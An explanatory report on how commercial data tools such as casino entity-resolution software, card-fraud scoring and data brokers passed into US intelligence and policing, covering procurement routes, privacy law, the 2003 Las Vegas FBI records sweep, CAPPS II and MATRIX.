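# How commercial AI and data tools pass into state surveillance, intelligence and policing

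## How state agencies obtain technology built for business

The US Department of Homeland Security has a licence for commercial software that compares faces. Staff across the department use it, including to check travellers' identities at airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the purchase in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) as a fixed-price order for a product already on the market.

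Governments have long bought equipment from companies. But since the 1990s, companies have developed much of the best software for analysing people and their records first for other customers, such as casinos, lenders, payment firms and advertisers, and governments have adopted it later. In this report, a commercial capability passes into state security use when a police, border, intelligence or military agency takes up a product, method or body of data that a company first developed for businesses or consumers. *Venture capitalism for spy games* (Coster, 2013) recounts how the founders of the data-analysis company Palantir worked from software that PayPal had used to detect fraud, so Palantir counts. The phone spyware Pegasus does not count, because the Israeli firm NSO Group developed it for governments.

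### The routes into an agency

The way an agency obtains a tool (its procurement route) largely determines whether rival suppliers can bid, whether outsiders can read the terms, and whether elected representatives get a vote.

Agencies get involved with a product earliest when they invest in the company developing it. The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent, non-profit firm that invests public money in young companies whose products intelligence agencies may want. Small start-ups had little interest in government contracts at the time, according to Smith (2014), a lawyer who presented the model to a National Academies meeting. The founders copied the strategic investment arms of Intel, Motorola and Disney. In-Q-Tel works under a five-year charter and an annual contract.

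In-Q-Tel's staff look into about 1,000 companies a year (German, 2025, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*). Specialists vet the technology before the firm invests; one chief executive recalled two or three months of questions from people with doctorates. In-Q-Tel then either buys equity or agrees a "work program". Its *Our History* describes a work program as a development and licensing agreement, usually worth $500,000 to $3 million, under which the company adapts its product. In-Q-Tel (2024) presents itself as a non-controlling investor that takes a board observer's seat or rights to information. It introduces companies to government users, who try their products, and it measures success by "pilots and adoptions" ahead of profit.

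The sums are small by industry standards. German puts the public funding at around $100 million a year and estimates total investment since 1999 at $1.8 billion or more. In-Q-Tel's endorsement matters more than its money, since by its own estimate commercial investors add about $40 for every dollar it invests. Technology can reach agencies quickly this way. In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a mapping company, in 2003, and within weeks, by In-Q-Tel's account, a Pentagon mapping agency was using the software to support troops in Iraq. Google later bought Keyhole and released a commercial version of the software as Google Earth, so technology also moves from state use to the commercial market.

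In-Q-Tel does not disclose all of its investments or their total. Press critics have pointed out that it works outside normal procurement rules and that some of its board members had ties to companies it backed. Its client list has nevertheless grown well beyond the CIA to include the FBI, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security and the British and Australian intelligence services. In October 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, joined with the CIA and In-Q-Tel to bring prototypes to battlefield evaluation within twelve months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026).

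Federal agencies buy most things through ordinary contracts. The agency states what it needs, invites offers and chooses a supplier under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Full and open competition is the default, though Congress allows exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* explains. The face-matching licence at Homeland Security came under this rulebook. An agency can also get a new capability as part of a product it is buying for another purpose. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for.

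Under a framework contract, one agency negotiates prices and terms in advance, and other agencies order from the resulting catalogue. Resellers hold many of these contracts and offer other companies' products through them, so public spending records may list the reseller but not the maker. Homeland Security used the General Services Administration's catalogue to buy a generative AI tool that helps draft local disaster plans. Officials told GAO that they would have missed their deadlines if they had used a new contract. However, the terms of the existing contract gave them no way to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

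An "other transaction" is an agreement that Congress lets certain agencies make outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Officials negotiate from scratch whatever terms they think protect the government. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) traces the authority to 1989, when Congress gave it to the Pentagon's research agency for research projects. Congress later extended it to the whole defence department, and to prototypes and production. The legal definition of a prototype project includes a novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes, so a finished product can qualify. If the agency held a competition for the prototype project and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award the production work to the same company without another competition. Defence spending commitments through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016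 to over $18 billion in 2024. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies.

Local police can also obtain technology through federal grants and free trials. A grant lets a city acquire equipment that its own budget would not cover. Oakland, California, began building a surveillance centre with federal port security money, and the city council confined the project to the port in 2014 after residents objected. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs gathered from the web, gave free trial accounts to individual officers, and some police departments learned of the accounts only when reporters called.

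The last two routes deliver data. Under a data subscription, an agency pays for continuing access to records that a data broker has collected from many sources. The US government calls these records commercially available information because, in principle, anyone can buy them. Babel Street, which sold phone location tracking to several agencies, used non-disclosure clauses to keep the service confidential, according to Dorf on Law's *Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021). The other route is through a company's private customers, who may give an agency what their own devices record. Until January 2024, Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, offered a tool that let police ask residents for footage.

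| Route | Competition | Public record | Vote by elected representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel investment | None under procurement rules | Partial; some companies stay secret | On overall funding only |
| Ordinary contract | The default, with exceptions | Usually, unless classified | Rare for a single federal purchase; common for large local ones |
| Framework or reseller | Mostly when the framework is set up | Usually, sometimes under the reseller's name | Rare |
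| Other transaction | Expected for the prototype, optional for follow-on production | Thinner than for a contract | On overall funding only |
| Federal grant to police | Grant rules call for it, with exceptions | The grant, less often the product | Often, when a council accepts the money |
| Free trial | None | Usually none | None |
| Data subscription | Often limited | The contract at most | Rare |
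| Private customer's data | None | Usually none | None |

Some cities, including Oakland and Seattle, have closed part of this gap by requiring their councils to approve surveillance technology however it is acquired. For intelligence agencies, the gap is partly deliberate. In *Oversight of Intelligence Procurement*, Brunette (2024) explains that they depart from open tendering because the products are often patented and sensitive enough that only a trusted supplier will do, and because targets who learn what an agency has bought can evade it more easily. These conditions also make abuse easier to hide. Kyle Foggo, once the CIA's third-ranking official, steered contracts to a close friend, saying he needed people he could trust, and went to prison for fraud. Brunette proposes that an independent authority rule on each claim of secrecy, and that legislatures approve purchases for ordinary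 policing, where the case for secrecy is weaker.

### The preference for commercial products

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires US federal agencies to prefer commercial products and services, and to research the market before commissioning their own. Roughly, a product is commercial if its maker sells it or offers it to the general public, and it can still count as commercial after some modification for government use. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation implements this preference through simplified procedures modelled on those of private business.

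In April 2025 President Trump reinforced the rule with *Executive Order 14271* (White House, 2025). An official who wants a custom system must now explain why no commercial one will do, and support the case with market research and a price analysis. A senior procurement executive must then approve or refuse the request in writing. A year later Vought (2026), the president's budget director, reported in *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal year 2024 had still gone to non-commercial products and services. He ordered agencies to account for every recent non-commercial award above $10 million.

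An official who wants to build a tool therefore has to do the paperwork. The preference for buying does not itself require an official who buys a tool designed for lenders or shops to explain how it will affect the people on whom the agency uses it; that question falls under privacy law.

### What privacy law requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search. Under the third-party doctrine, however, a person who gives information to a company usually loses the amendment's protection for that information. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied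 the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Both decisions came before companies kept detailed records of nearly everyone's daily life.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the reach of *Miller* and *Smith*. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that access to seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, because a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. It also found that the owner had not shared them in any ordinary sense, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and modern life is hard to manage without one. The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and it did not consider collection for national security.

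In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near a robbed credit union. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to turn on location recording. Six justices rejected the government's position, five of them by extending *Carpenter*. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. But both cases concerned records that police compelled a company to produce, not data that an agency buys. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, reports the government's view that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant to buy data.

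The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles information about identifiable people. The agency must state what it will collect and why, how it will use and secure the data, with whom it will share the data, and what chance people have to refuse. A senior official of the same agency reviews the assessment, and no outside body has to approve it. The agency publishes it where practicable, which can inform the public that a system exists, but the assessment does not limit how the agency uses the system. The Act exempts national security systems and does not apply to state or local police. In 2017, a privacy group lost a lawsuit over a missing assessment because the judges found that it had no standing to sue.

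Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as public safety. The law must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials will apply it. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect and store it, so a European agency cannot avoid Article 8 merely because the data is on sale. The European Union's 2016 directive on police data also requires a legal basis, and it lets police use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. Governments can still write that legal basis broadly, and national security lies largely outside EU law.

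### Why agencies buy

Officials' most concrete complaint is that purchasing is slow. Staff at all five agencies that GAO questioned said that traditional purchasing is poorly suited to the pace of AI development. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, so an agency that insists on building its own may wait longer for a worse system.

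Cost is another reason for agencies to buy commercial products. A company with thousands of business customers spreads its development costs over all of them, while an agency that commissions its own system pays for all of it, including the mistakes. Commercial customers have also already found many of the faults. A payment company loses money whenever its software misses a fraud or blocks an honest buyer, so it has good reason to measure both kinds of error and drop a product that makes too many.

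The strongest reason for intelligence agencies to use commercial data tools is the failure to connect records before the attacks of 11 September 2001. By March 2000, the CIA had information that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not add either man to the State Department's terrorist watchlist until late August 2001, although both had lived in San Diego under their own names. The national commission that investigated the attacks blamed poor sharing and management of information across agencies. Businesses were by then selling software that linked scattered records about one person, and an agency that declined to use it would have struggled to justify that decision after another attack.

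These are good reasons, but they justify less than agencies sometimes claim. The failure of 2001 supports joining up records about suspects the government had already identified much more strongly than it supports collecting records about everyone else. Commercial testing also has limits, because it judges errors by what they cost a business. A shop that mistakes a customer for a known thief may lose a sale, but the same mistake by the police may lead them to arrest someone.

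### Questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every case, from the casino software of the 1990s to the language models of 2026.

- What did the company build the tool to do, and for whom? The answer shows which errors its makers had reason to care about.
- How did the tool reach the agency? A free trial and a competed contract leave very different records behind.
- What rule applied on the day it arrived? Sometimes a statute already covered the use, and sometimes the only limits were the supplier's own usage policy, its terms for what customers may do with the product.
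- What oversight came, and what triggered it? Oversight here means binding limits or checks from someone other than the agency using the tool, such as a court, a legislature, a regulator or an auditor.
- What remained afterwards? An agency may cancel a contract and keep the data, or close a programme and move the software to another office.

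## Casino software for finding hidden relationships

Nevada keeps a list of people whom casinos must turn away, including known cheats, felons and self-declared gambling addicts. A casino that does business with anyone on the list risks a fine or the loss of its licence. Casinos also have to watch their own staff, since a dealer working with a player can bring a pre-arranged deck into a game. *Decoding Jeff Jonas, Wizard of Big Data* (Newman, 2014) puts the possible loss from fraud at a quarter of a million dollars in fifteen minutes.

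Casinos often held the information that would expose these people, but in separate databases. The personnel office had dealers' addresses, the hotel had guests' addresses, and the security staff had the names of people they had caught. In the 1990s Jeff Jonas, a programmer, wrote a program to search these databases together. His company, Systems Research and Development (SRD), called it Non-Obvious Relationship Awareness, or NORA. Ellen Nakashima reported in *From Casinos to Counterterrorism* (2007) that whenever a player registered for a loyalty card or a hotel room, the player's details went to NORA.

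NORA is a form of entity resolution, software that decides which records in different databases refer to the same person or organisation. In *To Know Entity Resolution is to Love Entity Resolution*, Jonas (2022) dates his work on the problem to the 1980s, when a credit bureau's collection agency wanted to stop calling the same person twice about two debts.

### How the software works

*Threat and Fraud Intelligence, Las Vegas Style* (Jonas, 2006) divides the task into identity resolution, which determines whether two records describe the same person, and relationship awareness, which looks for connections between different people. Jonas argues that combining the two is more accurate than traditional matching and handles large amounts of data better. The five invented records below show how it works.

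| Record | Source | Name | Date of birth | Phone | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll, 2001 | Anna Reed | 14 March 1970 | 702-555-0188 | 12 Palm Street |
| 2 | Job application, 1998 | REED, ANNA | 3/14/70 | (702) 555-0143 | 40 Oak Ave, Apt 3 |
| 3 | Loyalty club, 2001 | Robert Kane | 2 September 1968 | 702-555-0119 | 7 Lake Road |
| 4 | Hotel registration, 1998 | Bob Kane | 9/2/68 | 702.555.0143 | 7 Lake Rd |
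| 5 | Loyalty club, 2001 | Susan Price | 30 June 1975 | 702-555-0162 | 40 Oak Avenue #3 |

The software first standardises the records. It reduces every phone number to ten digits, puts dates into one format, expands "Ave" to "Avenue" and treats "Bob" as a form of "Robert".

The software then matches identities. Records 1 and 2 have the same name and date of birth, so it treats them as one person, the dealer Anna Reed. Records 3 and 4 also have the same address, so it treats them as one Robert Kane. The phone numbers differ within each pair, but this doesn't prevent a match because people change their numbers. The software keeps the old ones.

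Comparing every record with every other would take too long, since a database of 100,000 records contains almost five billion pairs. In a 2019 interview on The Cyberlaw Podcast's *If I save Earth, you're gonna owe me*, Jonas compared his solution to doing a jigsaw. Someone holding a red and white piece tries it only against other red and white pieces. The software similarly uses a rough test to find plausible matches, then compares only those closely.

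Next, the software links different people who share a detail. Reed and Kane both gave the number ending 0143 in 1998. Neither uses it now, so comparing only their current records would miss the link. Reed and Price have both given the flat on Oak Avenue as their address.

Finally, it checks the links against rules the casino has written. Suppose the casino wants an alert whenever a dealer has ever shared a phone number or address with a guest who has won more than $10,000 at that dealer's table. Kane and Price have each won more than $10,000 at Reed's table, so the casino gets two alerts. NORA sent alerts within seconds by email, pager or mobile phone, according to In-Q-Tel (2002), and staff decided whether to investigate.

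The alert about Kane deserves attention, because he and Reed gave the same number in the same year. But suppose Reed left the flat in 1999, Price moved in a year later, and the two have never met. If the casino's records included both dates, the software could drop the link because the tenancies did not overlap. The records include neither, so Price looks as suspicious as Kane.

Jonas once sat on a plane beside a man who had lived in the same apartment as Mohamed Atta, one of the 11 September 2001 hijackers, but at a different time. He told The Cyberlaw Podcast that the address would cause the man trouble for a long time, because many systems don't account properly for dates. His interviewer, a former Homeland Security official, replied that a later tenancy might still matter if terrorists had passed on the lease, but Jonas thought it probably didn't.

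Longer chains make false links more common. eWEEK (2004) reported that SRD's software could follow connections across more than 30 degrees of separation. Two casino employees who had listed the same address would be one degree apart. A link across 30 degrees means very little. Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, made the same point about tracing telephone calls, saying that "everybody's connected" if investigators go far enough.

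The software could be very useful on a casino's own data. *A Powerful Grasp of the Nonobvious* (Garfinkel, 2006) describes a casino that loaded its lists of employees, vendors, players, known cheats and people arrested on the premises. The software found 24 active players who were known cheats and seven employees who were secretly also vendors. It also found 192 employees with possible relationships to a vendor, which would need checking before any could be counted as fraud. In a test for a bank, IBM planted 1,387 fictional records based on 572 people from a commercial watch list, and the software found 97 per cent of those people. That figure does not measure how many genuine customers the software linked to a suspect by mistake.

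Casinos could tolerate loose evidence because they took only minor action on it. When a team of card counters from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was winning at blackjack, Jonas obtained its business plan, learned that it recruited engineering students, and had their names typed in from the university's yearbooks. He accepted that most of the students had nothing to do with the team. The list helped casinos decide which heavy bettors to watch, and a wrongly suspected student could usually expect nothing worse than being asked to leave.

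### The route into government

Intelligence agencies also worry about employees with hidden ties to outsiders. In 1998 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, invited Jonas to speak at a conference on such insider threats, according to Newswise. In-Q-Tel invested in SRD in 2001 and again in July 2002. SRD's chief executive, John Slitz, described national security as "the ultimate application of asset protection" when announcing the second investment.

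IBM bought SRD in January 2005 and sold the software as Entity Analytic Solutions. Jonas stayed on and developed a successor called G2. He later founded Senzing, which sells entity resolution software and lets people with small databases use it for free.

Since 2012 election officials have used his software to clean up voter rolls. The non-profit Electronic Registration Information Center compares voter and driving-licence records from its member states (24 by early 2019). If a voter registered in Colorado appears in Oregon's licence records, the center suggests that Colorado contact the voter. A wrong match is therefore discovered when the voter objects. People whom an intelligence agency has wrongly matched seldom find out, so they cannot correct the mistake.

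Much less is documented about which agencies used NORA itself. In 2002 Slitz claimed that it had value for "a wide range of government agencies", but he named none. KDnuggets' *Data Mining and Counterterrorism* (2007), discussing Nakashima's article, describes casino software as making its way into agencies such as Homeland Security. None of this shows what data an agency ran through the program or what it did with the results. The most specific claim concerns an FBI operation in Las Vegas.

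### The Las Vegas records sweep of December 2003

On 20 December 2003 FBI headquarters told Ellen Knowlton, who ran the bureau's Las Vegas office, that al-Qaeda might have an interest in the city over New Year. The warning contained no names, target or plot, she said in the 2007 television documentary *Spying on the Home Front*. Homeland Security raised the national alert level on 21 December.

To learn who was in Las Vegas, FBI agents asked hotels, airlines, storage companies and car and truck rental firms for customer lists, and they also covered Laughlin, Nevada, and St George, Utah, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Hotel lists sought*. CBS News' *Feds Roll On Vegas Rollers* reported that the airline request covered everyone who arrived or left between 22 December and 4 January. Rod Smith (2003), in *Airlines, Hotels Ordered to Give FBI Information*, wrote that hotels were supplying names,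 addresses and identification details but not gambling records.

Investigators had previously brought casinos a list of suspects and asked whether any were staying there. Alan Feldman, an executive at the casino company MGM Mirage, said he knew of no earlier request for everyone's records. Smith and Young write that the FBI collected the records of about 250,000 visitors. The Washington Post's *The FBI's Secret Scrutiny*, published in November 2005, gives a figure of close to a million, but that is an estimate of how many people passed through the city in two weeks, based on average tourist numbers.

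Knowlton said that her office copied the records onto CDs and sent them to Washington, where staff compared the names with terrorist watch lists. The Washington Post describes a wider search, in which a shared address, utility account or telephone call could connect a visitor to a known suspect. NORA was built to find such links, and Smith and Young's unnamed sources said that the FBI used Jonas's software. Bill Young, the county sheriff at the time, answered "I believe he was" when asked whether Jonas had helped, but would not say whether anyone had used the software. In *What Happens In Vegas…*, the film's producer, Young, says that IBM refused to let Jonas be interviewed on camera. The FBI's use of NORA is therefore plausible, but no official has confirmed it in these accounts.

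The comparison produced a few similar names. By about 29 December the FBI had gone through everything and found no known terrorists or associates. Smith and Young later learned that the warning was a mistake because someone had misread a suspected al-Qaeda message.

#### Disputed powers and records

Sources disagree about how the FBI obtained the records, and in particular about the role of national security letters. These are written demands for customer records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, and the recipient is barred from disclosing the demand. The FBI could already demand records from banks without a judge's approval, and a law signed on 13 December, a week before the warning, had extended that power to hotels, travel agents and other businesses.

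Casino sources told Rod Smith at the time that the FBI had served such letters, and a former casino executive confirmed one to The Washington Post. The Las Vegas Sun (2004) also reported their use, along with grand jury and administrative subpoenas. But the columnist Jeff German (2005) reported that Knowlton had told about 20 casino executives that the FBI had not used any of the letters. She said many businesses volunteered the data, and others received an ordinary letter or a subpoena.

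One law enforcement official told The Washington Post that agents may have withdrawn the letters after using the threat of them to encourage casinos to cooperate. That explanation could reconcile the two versions, but the FBI's general counsel would not confirm or deny it. The secrecy rule makes the dispute hard to settle, because a company that received a letter could not lawfully contradict Knowlton.

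Accounts also conflict on what happened to the data. In late 2003 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, ordered agents to keep irrelevant records obtained through national security letters, which they had previously been required to destroy. The Washington Post reported two years later that the FBI had deleted nothing from Las Vegas. Knowlton told the casino executives that the records were in a vault in the city and that she had asked permission to destroy them. Her later account, in which CDs went to Washington, fits this only if Las Vegas kept a copy. By 2007 the FBI said it had destroyed everything, after keeping the data for more than two years.

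Declassified documents obtained by Wired showed that an FBI centre held hotel and car-rental records (*FBI's data-mining system sifts airline, hotel, car-rental records*, 2009). The centre was promoted as a tool for hunting terrorists, but investigators also used it in hacking and domestic criminal cases. The documents do not link its records to the Las Vegas sweep.

Casinos put some pressure on the FBI because they feared losing customers. Frank Fahrenkopf, head of their trade association, complained publicly in November 2005, as SecurityInfoWatch's *FBI's Eye on Las Vegas Vexes Gaming Industry* reported. Within weeks Knowlton met the executives and declared their main concerns "alleviated", but the meeting produced no binding rule.

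In September 2004 a federal judge struck down the provision for national security letters covering telephone and internet records, but the Justice Department said the ruling had no bearing on Las Vegas. In 2007 the department's inspector general found that the FBI had issued thousands of these letters improperly. Congress banned bulk collection through them in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass collection of telephone records. Under the ban, a hotel can still hand over its guest list voluntarily, as many businesses did in 2003.

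### Matching on hashed data

Jonas has long argued that developers can build privacy protection into the software. His main example is matching on hashed data, which SRD was offering by April 2004 under the name ANNA. He told The Register (2005) that he developed it because sharing information between organisations was "problematic".

A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can reverse the function to recover the text. A hotel and an agency can therefore hash their lists and look for strings that appear on both. They must standardise the records first, because "Bob Kane" and "Robert Kane" give unrelated strings. They can also add a secret key so an outsider cannot produce the same strings.

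In Las Vegas, the FBI could have compared its watch lists with the hotels' hashed guest lists and asked for details only about the matches, instead of holding records on some 250,000 people.

But the protection is far from complete. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so anyone with the key can hash them all and look up the results. Jonas acknowledges that hashed data can be attacked in many ways. He says that his voter-roll system requires a thief to steal two secrets from two places, and claims only that this is better than leaving the data readable. Garfinkel points out that organisations can also trace a match back to a person. He describes a system by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that avoids this. It counts how many people have used more than one homeless shelter without revealing who they are, which is enough for a researcher but not for an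 agency looking for a suspect.

Hashing also does not prevent false links. Reed's old address and Price's current one still match after hashing, and an analyst who sees only strings of characters is less likely to notice the mistake. Hashing does not limit whose records an agency may compare, and its availability does not oblige the agency to use it. When Congress closed Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to detect terrorist plots in records of everyday transactions, much of the work moved to the NSA's secret budget. Young reports that $4 million of research on protecting privacy did not move with it.

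## Credit and fraud scoring applied to travellers and suspects

NORA could show a casino that a dealer and a gambler had once given the same phone number, but it could not estimate how likely they were to be cheating. Lenders and card companies already had software that made this kind of estimate in the form of a risk score, a number computed from data about a person that estimates how likely some behaviour is, such as defaulting on a loan or using a stolen card.

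Within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, companies were proposing to score air passengers for terrorism risk. In the Los Angeles Times' *Databases May Be Used to Screen Air Travelers*, a software executive said engineers would look for characteristics that known terrorists shared, which might include travel history, financial transactions, family and nationality. Being a registered voter might count in a passenger's favour.

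### How a fraud score works

A bank that scores card payments for fraud starts with past payments. It can eventually label most of them as genuine or fraudulent, because customers dispute charges they did not make. It also records what it knew at the time of each payment, such as the amount, the type of shop and the time since the card was last used.

Software then fits a model to these cases. In a simple model, each fact has a weight, and the software adjusts the weights until fraudulent payments tend to score high and genuine ones low. A neural network processes the facts in several layers, so it can take account of how they combine. For example, buying a television and shopping abroad may each be normal for a customer, but buying a television abroad an hour after buying petrol at home probably isn't. The bank then tests the model on past payments that weren't used to fit it, to measure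 how often it is wrong.

Finally, the bank chooses a threshold. Suppose phoning a customer costs $5 and always stops the fraud, which would otherwise cost the bank $500. A call is then worth making whenever the estimated chance of fraud is above 1 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but bother more honest customers. Lenders make credit scores in much the same way, using records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

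HNC Software, a company in San Diego, sold a fraud-scoring neural network called Falcon. In 2001 it covered more than 400 million card accounts worldwide, according to CU Times. The technique began partly as military research. TechNewsWorld's *Neural-Network Technology Moves into the Mainstream* traces it to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and a firm founded by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Fair Isaac, which develops credit scores, later bought HNC, Hecht-Nielsen's company.

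### What companies tested on passengers

Soon after the attacks, HNC announced a deal to help pick out suspicious airline ticket purchases, such as one person buying many tickets. *Feds mulling new airline surveillance system* (Verton, 2002) reported that by February 2002 HNC was leading a team building one of two prototypes for the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA). One partner supplied customer-analysis software to most large US airlines. Another, the data broker Acxiom, collected information on land records, car ownership and magazine subscriptions. Aviation Week's *Computer-Assisted Prescreening System protopyte to be completed this week* puts HNC's contract with the Federal Aviation Administration at $551,000.

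HNC also received real passenger records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, American Airlines agreed in June 2002 to give TSA data on 1.2 million passengers, but the data went to four companies competing for a TSA contract. The Washington Times (2004) names them as HNC, Infoglide, Ascent Technology and Lockheed Martin. The airline said it had authorised its vendor to give the records only to TSA, but the vendor's lawyer disputed this. Lockheed Martin won the contract to build the system, according to Nextgov's *TSA awards passenger screening contract* (2003).

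HNC therefore had both a prototype, which drew on card-fraud technology, and passenger records to test it on. These accounts include no trial results, and TSA never used such a score to screen passengers at an airport.

For a US Army test, the airline JetBlue gave a contractor, Torch Concepts, the itineraries, names, addresses and phone numbers of a reported 1.5 million passengers. The contractor added demographic data and sorted the passengers into groups, such as young middle-income homeowners who had recently moved. In its slides, Torch Concepts (2003) concluded that known airline terrorists looked "readily distinguishable" from normal JetBlue passengers, but it already knew who the terrorists were. It also described a group of passengers with anomalous records, which it attributed to "erroneous entry, fraud, or mischief", so a model that looks for unusual records will also pick up typing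 mistakes.

From February 2002 to June 2003, TSA helped transfer more than 12 million passenger records from at least six airlines to agencies and contractors working on the new system, according to Nextgov's *IG* (2005).

### CAPPS II

Airlines already had a screening program, the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS). It checked reservations against a watch list and fixed rules about things such as one-way tickets and cash payments. TSA wanted to replace it with CAPPS II, which the government would run itself using much more data.

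GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) describes how CAPPS II was planned to work. Passengers would give their full name, home address, home phone number and date of birth when booking a flight. CAPPS II would send these to one or more data brokers, which would compare them with their own records and return a number showing how confident they were that the identity was genuine. TSA would then compute a separate risk score from government databases, including classified intelligence.

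Each passenger would receive one of three colours based on their risk score. Green passengers would go through normal screening, and yellow passengers would get extra checks. Red passengers would get no boarding pass, and TSA would notify the police.

The Congressional Research Service describes the broker's number as a level of risk, but TSA and GAO both describe it as a check on identity. In TSA and GAO's account, brokers would not have decided who was dangerous. In its public notice about the system, *Privacy Act of 1974* (2003), TSA also promised not to use credit scores or health records to assess risk. It said the assessment would look for known terrorists and people with "identifiable links" to them, which sounds closer to NORA than to Falcon. The Los Angeles Times' *New Plan to Screen Passengers Defended* reported in February 2003 that officials compared the whole system to a shop's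 credit-card check.

The identity check in CAPPS II had a weakness similar to that of a shop's card check, which mainly confirms that the card is valid. A terrorist who had stolen someone's name, address, phone number and date of birth could pass the CAPPS II check. GAO listed identity theft among the major risks to the system.

The best argument for CAPPS II was that it might subject fewer passengers to extra screening. TSA officials estimated that the old rules picked out 15 per cent of passengers, and they expected the new system to pick out 1 to 3 per cent. Americans were making about 600 million air trips a year, so the change could have spared travellers more than 70 million extra searches a year. The reduction remained a forecast because airlines feared lawsuits and boycotts, and TSA could not get enough of their data to test the system properly.

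#### From terrorists to warrants and visas

TSA first described CAPPS II as a way to stop foreign terrorists and their associates from boarding aircraft. By August 2003 its plans also covered domestic terrorists and people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes. TSA expected to link the system to US-VISIT, a programme that tracked foreign visitors, which the Congressional Research Service said could identify people in the country illegally.

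This is function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose, and it began before the system had screened anyone. TSA argued that the additions were consistent with aviation security, which is plausible for a fugitive wanted for a violent crime but much less so for a tourist whose visa has expired. In February, Mihir Kshirsagar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had warned that CAPPS II could turn airports into "an all-purpose police stop".

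After receiving more than 200 public comments, TSA did drop a proposal to keep some people's records for up to 50 years and narrow the list of bodies that could receive the data.

### MATRIX and the terrorism score

Seisint, a data company in Florida, computed a terrorism score within days of the attacks. It called the score the High Terrorist Factor and produced a list of 120,000 people who scored highly. ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security and the MATRIX program* (2004), a letter from the civil liberties group, reproduces the inputs from a presentation. They included:

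- age, gender and ethnicity
- credit history
- irregularities in Social Security numbers
- what people had done with their driving licences
- links to pilots
- deliveries sent and received
- closeness to "dirty" addresses and phone numbers, meaning ones that other suspects had used.

Lenders use credit history because many past loans show that it helps predict repayment. Seisint could not have had comparable evidence about terrorists, because there were too few of them. The company said it and law enforcement officials had derived the score from an unnamed "Terrorist Handbook".

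Seisint gave the list to the FBI, the Secret Service, the immigration service and Florida's state police. CBS News' *Privacy Backers Eye Matrix's Power* reports that the company claimed "several arrests within one week" and "scores of other arrests" in its presentation, without saying when or where. Phil Ramer, the head of intelligence at the Florida police, said his agency had found the list a useful starting point for some investigations but had never made an arrest on that evidence alone. A spokesman for the immigration service's successor could not confirm that the service had received it.

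The presentation included one measure of accuracy. Of the 80 people with the highest scores, five were among the hijackers, 45 were or might have been under investigation already, and 30 were unknown to the FBI. This was weak evidence of accuracy because Seisint had computed the scores after the attacks, using inputs that included intelligence and "investigational data". The software may have found the hijackers because investigators had already identified them.

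The score nevertheless helped Seisint win government work. In 2003 the Justice Department approved the company as the only data contractor for the Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX), and cited the terrorism score among its technical qualifications. MATRIX was formally a project of the states, but federal grants of $12 million funded it.

With MATRIX, police could search about 3.9 billion records from public and commercial sources, including driving licences, property records and criminal histories. An officer with only part of a number plate could use it to find possible owners and their photographs. Officials said they had removed the terrorism score, partly over privacy concerns. Associated Press reporters asked for documents showing this, but lawyers for the Florida police could not find any, so outsiders had no way to check the claim, though it may well have been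 true.

As many as 16 states joined MATRIX or seriously considered it, but only Connecticut, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania remained when the pilot ended in April 2005. States that dropped out cited the cost, overlap with systems they already had, and their own privacy laws. The original design required states to hand their records to a private company. A redesign let them keep the records, but it came too late to bring most of them back.

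By then, officers had run almost 1.9 million searches. On average, 22.6 per cent of the cases concerned fraud, 18.8 per cent robbery and only 2.6 per cent terrorism or national security, although the project took its name and much of its funding from the threat of terrorism. Faster searches may have helped with ordinary police work such as solving robberies.

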